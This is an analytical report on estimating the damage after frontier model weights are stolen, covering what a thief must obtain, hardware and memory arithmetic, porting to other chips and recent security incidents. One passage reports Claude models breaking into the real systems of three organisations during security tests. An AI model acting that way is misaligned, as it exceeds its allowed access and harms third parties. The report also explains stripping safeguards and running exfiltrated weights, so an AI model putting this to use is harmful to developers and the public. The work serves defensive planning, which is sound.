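# Assessing the damage after frontier AI model weights are stolen

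## What does a damage assessment after a weight theft have to find out?

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Its abilities are encoded in its weights, the numbers set during training. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, stored in files that someone with enough access to the developer's systems can copy. After a theft, the developer still has the model but no longer controls who runs it or for what. It cannot regain that control because it has no way to reach a copy on somebody else's machines.

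After a weight theft, the developer and its government need a damage assessment, which is a structured estimate of what an adversary obtained and what harm or advantage can follow from it. Intelligence services have written such assessments for decades after losing secrets to spies. Frontier models have no public precedent, so an assessor has to work out which questions to ask as well as answer them.

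### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model produces text by arithmetic. A program splits the input into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and converts them into numbers. It then passes the numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, with the weights as the multipliers. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a trained model this way is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

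Training comes earlier and costs far more. The developer's software works through an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights step by step to improve the model's predictions. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller amount of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to teach it to refuse certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model for other purposes.

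A thief with suitable hardware can run a stolen model and have it write software or look for flaws in a network, without understanding why it works. Someone who steals a document describing a machine still has to understand it and build the machine, and can fail at either step. But losing good research notes is worse in one respect, because they may teach the thief how to build the next model. Reading the weights reveals little about how the developer gathered its data or arranged the training, so a thief who has only the weights has one finished model that will become outdated.

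A thief who copies a model's weights gets its built-in safeguards, such as trained refusals, but not the external ones, which are the filters, account checks and monitoring that the developer runs around the model. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's document of that name, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only and runs broader blocking filters around Fable 5. A thief who copied the weights of either would have both models.

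### RAND's short answer

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for its study on preventing the theft of model weights. The study concentrates on weights because an attacker needs much less to use a stolen model than to reproduce one from scratch. Reproducing a model takes everything the developer needed: the computing power (thousands of GPU-years for GPT-4, by the estimate RAND cites), the training data and the unpublished improvements in method. RAND argues that using a stolen model takes only two things besides the weights.

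To run a stolen model, a thief needs computing power for inference and the model's architecture as well as the weights. RAND put the cost of inference at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, or under seven dollars for a million words. (RAND's own conversion, $0.0065 "per word", is evidently a mistake for per thousand words.) The architecture specifies how many layers the model has and how numbers pass between them. Without it, the thief doesn't know how to combine the weights. RAND did not expect this to delay a thief for long, because an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, many employees need to know it, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND judged unrestricted abuse of the model "eminently feasible" for a thief who has the weights, the architecture and the computing power.

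The rest of the assessment tests that claim, which RAND offered as a reason for guarding weights. RAND's study did not examine what thieves can do afterwards, and it expressly excluded planning for the aftermath of a theft. The price per token applies only once somebody has assembled and set up enough accelerators, the chips built for AI work, to hold the whole model, and a thief may not have them. "Abuse" also covers tasks of very different sizes. RAND's two prerequisites seem about right for getting one forbidden answer out of a model, which takes a few thousand tokens. They are only a starting point for running thousands of copies as agents, each working for hours with tools, because that takes a data centre and agent software, the code that gives a model its tools, memory and work loop.

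### The questions and what hangs on them

An assessor therefore needs to know how many copies of the model could be used, how soon, and for which tasks. The table lists the questions, with examples of the decisions that depend on each.

| Question | What the assessor estimates | Decisions that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the thief take? | Whether the copy is complete, which version it is, and what left with it: code, agent software, passwords, research notes | Which passwords and keys to replace; which unreleased work to treat as exposed |
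| What hardware can it use? | How many accelerators the thief can get, and how much work the model could do on them | Whether to ask cloud companies to look for the model; where to tighten controls on chips |
| What skills does it have? | Whether its engineers can get so large a model running, and running well | Which suspects to take seriously as users of the model, and which only as sellers |
| How easily do the safeguards come off? | The cost of removing refusals, and any ability lost on the way | Whether to prepare for everything the model can do or for a narrower range |
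| What is the added capability? | What the thief can do now that its best alternative did not already allow | Whom to warn: software makers and network operators, or health agencies and DNA-synthesis firms |
| How soon can it act? | The time to operational use, meaning the first use for the thief's real purpose | How fast to warn, and on how much evidence |

These answers depend on one another. Poor hardware and inexperienced engineers both lengthen the time to operational use. A high estimate of added capability matters little if the thief can generate only a small volume of tokens, unless its purpose requires no more than that. If a model of similar ability is already free to download, the theft may matter little to anyone except the developer, whose commercial losses may still be severe.

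The assessor also has to identify which kind of loss the theft could cause. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda of July 2026, names two. A thief could strip the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale, and a rival state could erase what may be years of technological advantage. Redistribution makes the damage harder to estimate because a group with no accelerators can still do great harm by publishing the files, and the estimate then has to cover everyone who downloads them. The loss of a technological lead calls for a different response, since warning hospitals or software makers would not address it.

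The most urgent decision is when to warn others. Suppose the model is unusually good at finding flaws in widely used software, and the makers of that software would need 45 days to find and repair the worst of them. If the thief needs 60 days to put the model to use, the developer can spend two weeks improving its estimate before it tells anyone. If the thief needs only 30, some repairs will come too late even if the developer gives warning on the first day, and each day spent on analysis delays them further. But an early warning may also reveal to the thief that the developer has noticed the theft, which would harm the investigation. The people deciding when to warn therefore need a range for how long the thief will take, especially its early end, rather than a single best guess.

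### How real is the case?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no thefts of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. RAND had counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, "arguably two", but those models, Meta's LLaMA and one from the French company Mistral, leaked after the developers had given copies to outsiders.

Several incidents that became public in 2026 resembled a theft of weights but were something else. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reported that in September American law-enforcement and intelligence officials accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their own models on the output of American ones. Distillation produces an imitation of a model without copying its weights. In April, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an access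 key that let them use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to the blog post on its *August 2026 Risk Report*. It would not have had that remedy if the weights had been stolen.

Other cases involve access to a company's information or systems. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that prosecutors allege a former OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room to capture talk about the company's technology. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of a rival's model. Stealing the weights would take more than breaking in, but the Hacktron case raises the question of how much effort breaking in takes.

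The public record probably understates the danger. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice, and neither a thief nor an embarrassed company has much reason to announce the theft. Outsiders can judge the strength of the defences somewhat better.

The usual scale for this comes from RAND's study, which defines five security levels by the strongest kind of attacker that a developer's defences are likely to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals who go after easy targets. Level 3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and many insiders. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of states with strong cyber forces, and level 5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

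On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the ratings came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the story. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the *Financial Times* that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

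Anthropic objects more to the exact rating than to the main point, which it concedes. It said in its August risk report that its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that standard. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker, consisting of the anonymous ratings, Rosen's judgement and a competitor's remark about the whole industry.

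The gap may not close soon. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes Rosen's remedies as cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees near sensitive material, all of which could slow the development of new models. Meanwhile, the motive for theft is growing. Anthropic's risk report includes the argument that stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive each time a developer closes a legitimate or semi-legitimate route, by checking customers more strictly or making distillation harder. Recruitment is another way in. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had already sought jobs there.

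It is safer to treat the thief's identity as an assumption and repeat the damage estimate for each kind of thief the evidence allows. If the defences were strong enough to stop criminals, a state is a fair first guess, but an insider may have acted alone and looked for a buyer afterwards. Even a full trial can leave the beneficiary in doubt. ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge upheld the guilty verdict against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing the company's AI trade secrets. The judge dismissed the economic espionage charges for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. An assessor with only days to work will know less than that court did.

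### A model to calculate with

Estimates of hardware and time depend on the size of the stolen model, and the leading developers do not publish their models' sizes. For GPT-4, RAND had to rely on an outsider's estimate from a podcast, which put the weights somewhere in the terabytes. The calculations that follow therefore use an invented model, called the example model. It has 2 trillion parameters (the individual weights), of which 100 billion are active for any one token. Each parameter takes up one byte of storage, so the files total 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes.

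The model has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 100 billion of them, a twentieth, for each token. This design is called mixture-of-experts. The thief's accelerators still have to hold all 2 terabytes in memory, because the next token may need any part of the network. The arithmetic for each token depends only on the 100 billion active parameters, so running the model takes a lot of memory but little computation for its size.

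Two terabytes fit on a portable drive. Sending them takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or about eighteen days at 10 megabits per second. RAND considered the large size of frontier models an advantage for defenders, since an unauthorised copy of that size is easier to spot, and Anthropic lists limits on outgoing traffic among its controls. For the assessor, a slow transfer also means that the thief may have had most of the files, and time to prepare the hardware for them, weeks before anyone raised the alarm.

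## What did the thief take, and what skills does it need to make it work?

A developer keeps several versions of each model, along with a lot of related software and data, so two thefts of 2 terabytes each can do very different harm. The assessment therefore starts with an inventory of what the thief took. The inventory also shows how much skill the thief needs, because the thief has to rebuild or replace whatever it didn't take.

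### Which version of the model

The released model is one the thief could already use as a customer. Stealing it removes the external safeguards and lets the thief fine-tune the model freely. The developer knows this version best, from its own tests and from users' reports.

Losing an unreleased model is usually worse than losing a released one. Nobody outside the company has seen what it can do, so the makers of software it could attack have had no chance to prepare, and the developer may have only partly tested it. But the newest files are not always the most dangerous, because they may be a snapshot from the middle of training that is weaker than the model already on sale.

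Developers also train versions of a model that don't refuse requests, which they use internally to measure its full abilities. A thief who steals one of these doesn't have to remove the built-in safeguards, and avoids any loss of ability that removing them would cause.

Before any fine-tuning, the pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. It hasn't been trained to refuse requests, but it also doesn't reliably follow instructions or work through long tasks with tools. A criminal group would find it awkward to use. A rival AI developer might prefer it to the finished assistant, because the developer could do the later training its own way.

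### What left with the weights

| Item | What it adds | What the thief has to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture code | The exact order of the calculations, with settings that leave no trace in the weights | Reconstruct the calculation from the weights and from published models |
| Tokenizer | The table that turns text into numbered tokens and back | Work out which piece of text each number stands for |
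| Inference software | Fast, tested operation across many chips | Adapt public software |
| Agent software | The tools, memory and work loop that the developer built for this model | Use public agent software or write its own |
| Training code | Methods for building the next model | Rely on its own methods |
| Training data | Material for building the next model | Collect or buy its own |

The architecture code and the tokenizer are tiny compared with the weights. An alarm set to catch large transfers will miss them, so finding no sign of their theft is little evidence that they weren't taken. The training data may be larger than the model. RAND cites a rumour of more than 10 terabytes for GPT-4, five times the size of the example model, but says developers often scrape such data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, which means much of it was never exclusive. Losing the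 practice tasks and expert-written examples that a developer commissions for the later stages of training would be more serious.

Training code matters mainly if the thief builds models itself. It is useless to a criminal who wants to break into banks, but it could eventually be more useful than the weights to a state with its own AI companies.

Agent software can also leak separately from the weights. Digital Applied, a digital agency, describes a leak of source code from Anthropic's coding agent, which people copied across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. If the victim of a weight theft has had a similar leak, the assessor should count the leaked code as part of what the thief has, whoever leaked it.

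### How investigators bound the loss

Investigators can list the accounts and machines the intruder controlled and check which of them could read the weights. At a well-run company, few accounts and machines should have that access because, as RAND observes, most work with a model doesn't require full read access to its weights. Everything the intruder could have read sets an upper limit on the loss. To set a lower limit, investigators check the logs for what the intruder read and sent out, including network records of how much data left, when, and to which addresses.

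Either limit can be wrong. Companies keep logs for a fixed period, and an intruder may have entered before the oldest surviving entry. An intruder with administrator rights can also delete or alter the logs. Developers routinely copy weights between their own data centres, so a bulk copy may not stand out. Network records show the size of encrypted traffic but not its contents, and an insider who walks out with a drive leaves no network record. Assessors in espionage cases have had the same difficulty.

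The amount of data that left the network is also a poor guide to what the thief took. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief can repair heavily compressed weights after the theft. Suppose the storage logs show a hijacked account reading all 2 terabytes of the example model, while the network records show only 300 gigabytes leaving. The safer assumption is that the thief has a working copy, perhaps slightly damaged, rather than about a seventh of the model.

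The intruder's own records would settle most of this, but investigators seldom get them. Anthropic once had them because the intruder was its own model. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed transcripts of its security tests and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

The scope of a break-in may be disputed even when the intruder reports it. In October 2026 the *Washington Post* described a draft report by Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency. Cathedral had been working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), Cathedral said its AI agents found a way in through third-party business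 software in less than 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the researchers did not reach users' conversations, source code or model weights. It also said that before those 12 hours, they had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software directly.

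According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's invitation. He judged the flaws serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

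Neither side says that weights were taken, and nothing in the public accounts suggests they were. But the parties still disagreed about what the intruder did, even though the case was about as easy to investigate as one could hope for, with a known intruder, a written report and an early alarm. The monitoring flagged "part" of the activity, and it is unclear how much it missed. The Slack messages included discussions of advanced AI models. After a weight theft, someone would have to read every such message, because a few paragraphs can be enough to describe an architecture.

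### What a bare file of weights reveals

If the thief took only the weights, it has a list of tensors, which are blocks of numbers, each with a size and usually a name. An engineer can count the layers, see how wide they are, and tell from the first tensor how many different tokens the model uses. In a mixture-of-experts model, the engineer can also count the experts, the sub-networks the model chooses among for each token.

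The stolen file may not include anything the developer set by hand rather than letting the model learn. The example model's file would show 2 trillion parameters, but it might not show that only 100 billion of them are active for any one token, because the code sets the number of experts to use. The tensors also don't record the activation function, a fixed curve that the program applies to the numbers between multiplications, because it has no weights.

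*How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, considers how much not knowing the architecture would slow a thief. The questioner had in mind an unreleased frontier model about which nothing was public, and wondered whether thieves would end up with "an inferior bizarro model". One respondent was fairly optimistic for the thief, because the names, sizes and order of the tensors reveal a lot, some file formats record architectural details outright, and if the model uses a standard activation function throughout, trying each of the known ones would not take long. But the respondent doubted that anyone could find the whole arrangement by brute force, given the number of tensors.

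Another participant estimated that the work would take between "many person-months and millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas the architecture contained. Most of that time would be spent reinventing the developer's algorithms. The upper figure is hard to take literally. A company of 5,000 people working on nothing else for five years would put in 25,000 person-years, so a thief facing millions would do better to build its own model from scratch. The lower figure is more useful, since developers borrow heavily from published designs.

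The same participant gave Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, as a reason for caution, because getting it to work properly took a fair amount of effort even with a paper describing it and an existing, faulty implementation. *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (Daniel and Michael Han, 2024) lists eight errors. The brothers, who run the fine-tuning company Unsloth, spent about a week on the problem. One error was an apparent misprint in Google's own technical report. Another came from storing each token's position in too coarse a number format, so that positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192. A third was that some public versions used the exact activation function, although Gemma's developers had trained the model with an approximation. Han (2024) explained in a later talk, *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, that the more exact function is still the wrong one for those weights.

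Errors of this kind are troublesome because the model still runs but gives worse answers, and a thief may not know that better ones are possible. The thief can compare the stolen copy's answers with those of the developer's public service, but only if the model has been released.

AI tools already help with such reconstruction, though the public examples are modest. SourcePulse's *reverse-engineering-gemma-3n* summarises one person's attempt to work out the design of a later Gemma model from a compiled file, using Claude and Gemini to interpret the low-level instructions and draft equivalent code. The attempt identified several unusual features of the design but had not produced a version that ran. This person also had an easier task than a thief with only the weights would have, because a compiled file contains the calculation as well as the numbers. In *Sharing a Swift port of Gemma 4 for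 mlx-swift-lm*, a developer describes writing working code for Gemma 4 from scratch, after code for Gemma 3 failed as soon as it tried to load the new weights. A second fault was harder to spot because the model loaded normally. The software garbled the prompt, and the output was incoherent.

The strongest reply in the LessWrong discussion was that the scenario is unlikely, because anyone who can steal the weights can very probably steal some of the code too. This seems right for most thefts, and the assessor can often check it by finding out which machine the weights were copied from. A machine that serves customers has to hold both the weights and the software that runs them, but a backup store may hold only the weights. Even then, the thief may learn the architecture from one of the many employees who know it. Unless there is good evidence otherwise, an assessor should assume that the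 thief knows the architecture or soon will. A long delay in getting the model to run is plausible only if the design is new, the thief didn't get the code, and nobody who knows the design has disclosed it.

### Running a very large model

Once the thief has the architecture, it must get the model running across many accelerators, because no single chip can hold it. Its engineers have to divide the model among the chips and keep data moving between them. They also need to schedule requests so that the chips stay busy, manage the memory that each conversation uses, notice when the output is subtly wrong, and restart machines that fail. These skills are specialised but no longer rare, since every company that hosts a large open-weight model needs them.

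Free software now does much of the work of running a large model. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks how well a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly as many as the example model, ran after the Chinese company DeepSeek published it. On the day of release, the two main public inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, ran it on Nvidia chips without major problems. Over the next six weeks, engineers tuning the software for one Nvidia chip, the B200, raised its output from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt. A thief who settled for the first working version would therefore have had about 60% of the output per megawatt that the engineers eventually achieved.

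On AMD's MI355X chip, the first working version produced one or two tokens per second for each user, which is slower than most people read. AMD's engineers increased its throughput more than a hundredfold in under a month. So an ordinary team loses little performance on Nvidia chips, but on other chips the model can be unusable without more skilled engineers.

Shan and colleagues put the total tuning effort at "thousands of engineering hours". A full-time engineer works about 2,000 hours a year, so that is at least one person-year and probably several, spread across multiple companies. A thief doesn't need to repeat most of this work, because the engineers contributed most of their improvements to the public programs.

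DeepSeek's model was easier to run than a stolen one would be in one respect: the company published the design, and public programs supported it from the start. For a stolen model, the thief's engineers have to write that support themselves. If the architecture resembles a published one, they can adapt existing code. If not, they may meet a fault like the one Shan and colleagues found in Nvidia's own inference program. The program was written for an internal width of 4,096, while the new model's was 7,168, and a built-in check stopped it with an error message. Nvidia's engineers removed the check, and for more than a week the program produced corrupted text without reporting an error. These engineers were specialists working on their employer's chips with a fully documented model, so a small group of thieves should expect to make similar mistakes and take longer to find them.

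Investigators can rule out few suspects for lack of skill. One or two engineers who have hosted large open-weight models could probably get a stolen model running on Nvidia chips if they also had its code. A group without such engineers can hire them or sell the files to another group that has them.

### Moving the model to another family of chips

A thief who can't get enough Nvidia chips may have to use another make, such as Huawei's Ascend. The weights carry over, but it is harder to move the kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a particular kind of chip, and the software that coordinates them. *KForge* (2026), a study of AI-written kernels, notes that porting a kernel from one kind of chip to another is "rarely a syntactic translation", meaning it usually takes more than swapping one programming language's words for another's.

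*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a move. Yu set up two versions of a smaller DeepSeek model, of about 300 and 540 gigabytes, on a machine with 16 Ascend chips. Huawei's existing adaptation of vLLM needed twelve patches before both models worked. Yu also had to switch off several speed optimizations that gave wrong results or crashed. The chips occasionally failed under sustained load, and the service had to restart. The worst fault appeared when Yu split the larger model into two stages on different groups of chips. The software mishandled the numbers passing between the stages and corrupted the output without reporting an error. Both models eventually ran correctly, and the larger matched or beat its reference scores on two standard tests.

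Yu is the study's only author, so the job doesn't seem to require a large team. But the example model would not fit on that machine. Splitting it over several machines would use more of the coordinating software, where Yu found some of the worst faults.

*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a more orderly port, by developers who had the advantage of knowing their model completely. They trained and ran the image-and-text model entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. One command at the start of each program redirected the instructions written for Nvidia chips. The developers then rebuilt the mixture-of-experts calculation with Huawei's kernels and served the trained weights unchanged.

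DeepSeek's experience could support either view. The market-research firm TrendForce reported that chips from Huawei and its Chinese competitor Cambricon could run the company's V4 models on the day of release, when support from chipmakers other than Nvidia had typically come months later. But Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* relays a claim by a social-media account linked to Chinese state television that DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software for Huawei's Ascend chips beforehand. The account had reason to present a late product as a patriotic choice. If it is right, the months of work came before the release instead of after it. A thief can't do that work until it knows the architecture of the model it is stealing.

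AI agents are reducing this labour. In December 2025, *KernelEvolve* (2025) described a system at Meta whose agents wrote correct kernels for all 480 combinations of operation and chip that Meta tested. Development time fell from weeks to hours, and the agents could write kernels for in-house chips that had not appeared in their training data. *AKG kernel Agent* (2025), from the same month, stated that existing methods could not consistently produce kernels that were both correct and efficient enough for production use. That was partly an argument for the new system it proposed, and AI coding has improved since. Chip makers now help too. According to *AIPC* (2026), AMD, Huawei and Intel publish packaged instructions that teach AI agents to work with their chips, and Huawei's cover converting a model, deploying it and diagnosing slow performance.

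A more lasting reason for doubt is that a correct kernel is only one part of a working model. Many of Yu's patches dealt with combinations of features that nobody had tested together, and testing operations one at a time would not have caught the corruption between the two stages. Agents can search for such faults too, but they need correct outputs to compare against, and a thief may not have them. If the Chinese government backs the thief, the assessor should assume that Huawei's engineers will give some help and that the port will succeed. A criminal group has little reason to attempt a port if it can rent Nvidia chips under a false name.

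### Rebuilding the agent software

Agent software is probably the easiest part to replace. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek had designed V4 to work with existing agent programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code and the publicly available OpenClaw. The same program can therefore work with models from different companies, and a thief can connect a stolen model to it in much the same way. The thief still has to give the model access to the thief's tools, translate between the model's format for using them and the program's, and check that the model doesn't lose track during long tasks. This is mostly ordinary programming, and the stolen model can write much of the code itself once it is running.

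Public agent software may not work as well as the developer's own. A model trained to use particular tools and a particular format will probably do best with those, and running hundreds of copies as a coordinated team takes more software than running one. If the thief didn't take the developer's agent software, the assessor can measure the difference by running its own copy of the model with public software. Until someone has done that, it is safer to assume that the thief loses little performance by using the public software.

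## What hardware does the stolen model need, and how much work could it do?

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to be in the accelerators' own fast memory. The minimum number of accelerators therefore depends mostly on the size of the weights and how much memory each accelerator has. How much work the thief can get out of the accelerators depends on how fast they read that memory and how many conversations they have room for at once.

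### Memory for one copy

The weights take up the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, which is 2 trillion bytes for the example model. The accelerators also need working memory. For every token in a conversation, the program stores some intermediate results, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole conversation each time it adds a token. The total is:

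> memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + tokens in use × working memory per token

"Tokens in use" is the total number of tokens across all active conversations, so it grows with context length and the number of users.

Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server holds eight H200s, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. That is too little for the example model, so it needs two servers. Its weights fit in their combined 2,256 gigabytes with 256 gigabytes left over, or 16 per accelerator.

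The number of conversations that fit in 256 gigabytes depends on the model's design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, compares how much working memory three models need per token: 70 kilobytes for DeepSeek-V3, 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. An agent in the middle of a long job might have 100,000 tokens of context, which would take up 7 gigabytes with DeepSeek's design and 52 with Llama's. The memory would therefore hold 36 such agents with DeepSeek's design, but only four with Llama's. The calculations below use DeepSeek's figure, though the developer knows the figure for its own model.

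Published models broadly confirm the formula. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists the version with one byte per parameter as fitting on a single server of eight H200s. The closest public match to the example model is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Moonshot stores most of the parameters in four bits, or half a byte, so the formula predicts 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the files and measured 1.56 terabytes, according to its *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026).

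Hyperstack's logs also show that the formula underestimates how much memory a model needs. An even split over 32 accelerators would have put about 45 gigabytes of weights on each, but they took up nearly 60, presumably because the software keeps some parts of the model on every chip. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of the inference program vLLM, reports that K3 "can barely fit" on a server of eight B300s, a newer Nvidia chip, even though its files should fill only two thirds of the server's roughly 2.3 terabytes of memory. The example model would fill 89% of the memory of two H200 servers. Sixteen H200s is therefore the minimum, which skilled engineers might achieve, but a less skilled thief may need three or four servers.

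The number of chips needed also tends to round up, because the software has to divide the model into equal parts. Hyperstack could split K3 over 16 or 32 chips but not over 20 or 40, and 16 of its 80-gigabyte H100s didn't have enough memory.

A thief can shrink the files by storing most parameters in four bits instead of eight. Four-bit formats also store scaling factors, and developers keep some parts of the model at higher precision, so K3 averages about 4.5 bits per parameter. At that rate the example model would take up 1.1 terabytes, slightly more than half its eight-bit size, and leave an H200 server with almost no working memory. The model would fit comfortably on one server of eight B300s.

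Rounding to four bits can reduce the model's quality, because four bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 256 for eight bits. Developers who publish four-bit models train them to tolerate the rounding. Moonshot trained K3 with the rounding in place from the first stage of fine-tuning, and vLLM's developers measured its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 94%. DeepSeek's V4 stores its experts in four bits and its attention layers in eight, according to Shan and colleagues.

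A model trained at eight bits has had no such preparation. Rounding it afterwards will probably reduce its performance slightly on short questions and more on long tasks, where one mistake can spoil hours of later work. The loss varies by model, but the developer can measure it by rounding its own copy. The thief can recover some of the lost performance with further training, as Brown and colleagues found for much heavier compression.

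### How fast the model runs

To produce a token, the accelerators have to read every weight that the token uses. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derived a formula for output speed from this. For a mixture-of-experts model it becomes:

> time per step = communication time + the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × active parameters × conversations ÷ arithmetic speed)

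Each step adds one token to every conversation. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read per second. The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

With a single user, the chips running the example model must read 100 gigabytes for each token. An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second, so 16 of them take 1.3 milliseconds. The chips also have to exchange partial results. Erdil assumes that each layer requires four exchanges, which get slower as more chips take part. If the example model had 93 layers, as K3 does, the exchanges would add 2.2 milliseconds on 16 chips. The total would be 3.5 milliseconds per token, or about 280 tokens per second.

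Real systems are slower than that. Erdil found that commercial services ran the Llama 3 models at at least half the speed his formula allowed. For K3 on eight GB300 chips, the same formula gives roughly 440 tokens per second, but vLLM's developers measured 111. Doubling the chips to 16 raised the speed only to 118, which fits Erdil's point that communication between chips eventually cancels the gain from adding hardware. DeepSeek's engineers calculated a limit of 67 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 on their network, and users got 20 to 22. So a thief should expect between a quarter and a half of the theoretical speed, or 70 to 140 tokens per second for a single user of the example model.

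Speculative decoding can improve on this. A small extra model predicts the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass. This raised K3's speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens per second. The thief would also have to steal or train the small model. Shan and colleagues found that the method helps less, and can even slow generation down, when the system is serving many users.

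Serving one user at a time wastes most of the hardware's capacity. Once the chips have read a weight, they can use it for every conversation that needs it, so running 36 agents together takes much less than 36 times as long as running one. With a mixture-of-experts model, running only a few conversations together saves less time, because different tokens need different experts. With a few dozen conversations, the chips read nearly all 2 terabytes of weights at every step.

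For 36 agents, each with 100,000 tokens of context, the chips read about 2,250 gigabytes per step, including the working memory. Reading takes 29 milliseconds and communication adds 2, so the theoretical output is about 1,140 tokens per second across all agents. At 40% of that, a mid-range figure for real systems, the thief gets about 460 tokens per second, or 13 per agent.

Working memory limits how many conversations 16 chips can handle at once. They run out of it long before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, which would happen only above about 4,000 simultaneous conversations. A thief with more chips can therefore get more work from each one. Spreading one copy of the model over 64 H200s instead of 16 raises the working memory left on each chip from 16 to 110 gigabytes, so each chip can serve about seven times as many agents.

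### Checking against a large service

Over 24 hours in February 2025, DeepSeek's entire service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to DeepSeek figures reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that the service used an average of 227 servers, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That is about 1,070 output tokens per second per chip, averaged over the day and across all chips, including those processing input.

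DeepSeek's models had 37 billion active parameters. The example model has 2.7 times as many, which lowers the estimate to about 400 output tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek's conversations also averaged only about 5,000 tokens of context, and its engineers had designed the model and its software together. A thief running agents with long contexts should expect perhaps half as much, or 200 tokens per second per chip.

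The result is similar for a more recent model, DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, puts the cost of running it on H200s at $0.92 to $1.09 per million tokens, with each chip costing $1.22 an hour (*DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*). That implies 310 to 370 tokens per second per chip, of which half, or about 155 to 185, were output.

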